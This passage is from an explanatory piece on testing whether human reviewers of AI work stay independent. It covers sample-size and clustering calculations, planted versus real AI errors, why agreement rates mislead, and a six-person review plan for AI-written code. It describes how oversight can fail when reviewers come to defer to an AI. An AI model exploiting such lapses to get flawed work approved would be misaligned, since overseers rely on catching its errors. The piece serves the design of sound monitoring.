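Here n is the number of errors each group must judge, p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With miss rates of 40% and 60%, n is about 97.

Detecting smaller effects requires far larger trials. A rise from 40% to 50% takes about 388 errors in each group to detect, and the difference between 36% and 40% in the table takes about 2,300. To show that misses on the AI's errors rose more than misses on planted ones, the organisers need roughly twice as many errors of each kind, because they have to estimate four rates instead of two.

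These are numbers of errors, not cases. If the AI errs once in a hundred cases, a reviewer would have to go through about 9,700 ordinary cases to encounter 97 errors, so a trial has to collect the errors in advance.

The formula also assumes that every judgment is independent of the others. In practice, one reviewer judges many items, and a careless person will miss a lot of them. To allow for this, the organisers multiply n by:

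**1 + (m − 1) × c**

Here m is the number of errors each person judges and c is the correlation between one person's results on different errors. If each person judges 20 errors and c is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each group needs 282 judgments instead of 97, or 15 reviewers. Giving each person more errors soon stops helping, because with this correlation one reviewer's judgments can never count for more than ten independent ones. Each group therefore needs at least ten people. Comparing reviewers with their own earlier scores can reduce the number of reviewers needed, since it removes steady differences in ability. But if reviewers all judge the same few errors, the results may reflect those errors more than the course.

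### How unmatched errors give a false result

If the AI's errors in the set are harder to catch than the planted ones, a reviewer whom the AI has never influenced can look dependent, as in the first example of the ratio. Planted errors that are too hard to catch can hide a real loss of independence.

The AI's known errors may be a misleading sample, because they include only the errors somebody caught. Suppose an AI has made 50 errors that are easy to spot and 50 that are hard to spot, and people have found 45 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones. Only 36% of the known errors are hard to spot, compared with 50% of all the errors. The missing errors matter most, because they are the kind reviewers tend to overlook. To find some of them, the organisation can re-examine a random sample of approved work much more thoroughly than usual, with extra tests and several people.

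An update to the AI can also distort the measurement. If a new version makes fewer simple slips, its remaining errors will be harder to catch on average, so reviewers will miss a larger share of them even if the reviewers themselves haven't changed. Keeping the old errors in the set for a while makes it possible to tell whether the errors have become harder or the reviewers have become worse at catching them.

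### Why agreement is a poor measure

Counting how often a reviewer agrees with the AI is much easier, since nobody needs to know the right answers. But very different reviewers can have the same agreement rate. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A perfect reviewer approves those 900 and rejects the 100 errors, so they agree with the AI 90% of the time. A reviewer who rejects every tenth case without looking also agrees 90% of the time, but misses about 90 of the 100 errors and rejects about 90 pieces of sound work.

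Agreement can also hide a reviewer's dependence because most cases are easy. In the English screening data, readers disagreed on 3.57% of all women when the first decision was hidden and 3.37% when it was visible, a difference small enough to dismiss. The influence became obvious only when Cooper and colleagues looked at the women the first reader had wanted to recall. Similarly, Fogliato and colleagues' two groups matched the AI on 89% and 91% of all findings, but most of those findings were absent.

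Ghanem suggests a useful check that needs only a rough idea of the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong in about 5% of cases and a reviewer hasn't overruled it in months, that person probably isn't reviewing. A reviewer who overrules it 5% of the time may still be rejecting the wrong cases, so passing this check doesn't show that someone is reviewing well.

### An illustration with six reviewers

Suppose a team reviews 100 AI-written changes to a program each week, 30 of which could do serious harm. This plan is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

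| Reviewers | What they learn about the AI | How they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained readers | Where it fails, and how to follow its steps | Read the code, then compare their verdict with the AI's reasons |
| Two untaught readers | Nothing | Read the code and the requirement, and never see the AI's verdict or reasons |
| One tester | Where it fails | Writes tests from the requirement and tries to break the program |
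| One specification reviewer | Nothing | Asks users what the requirement has left out, and settles disputes |

In the first month, before anyone takes the course, all four readers judge a set of matched errors. The team then draws lots to choose which two to train. Each serious change goes to one trained and one untrained reader, who record their verdicts separately. Each of the other 70 changes goes to one reader, chosen at random. That makes 130 reviews a week, or about 33 per reader.

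Either reader can stop a change. If a trained reader withdraws an objection after seeing the AI's reasons, that reader can't approve the change alone, and the change goes to the tester. If a test can't settle the objection, the change goes to the specification reviewer. If 27 of the 30 serious changes are sound and the readers raise false alarms at the rates given earlier, the team will hold up three or four sound changes a week.

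Each reader's ordinary work also includes two known errors a week, one made by the AI and one planted. The team's manager keeps a list of these errors and makes sure none reaches the finished program. After 49 weeks, the trained and untrained pairs will each have judged 98 of the AI's errors.

If they were independent, 98 judgments per group would be enough to detect a rise from 40% to 60%, but each group has only two people. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, 98 judgments from two people give about as much information as 17 independent ones. Six teams like this, with 12 trained and 12 untaught readers in total, would be enough. A single team can still use its figures as a warning, for example if a trained reader keeps finding planted errors but has approved the last eight errors the AI made itself.

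The untaught readers also need monitoring, because they handle AI-written code every week and might come to regard the AI's habits as normal even though they never see its reasons. The manager can give the same errors to new staff each year and compare the results. If the newcomers catch AI errors that the untaught readers have started to miss, one of them should replace an untaught reader.
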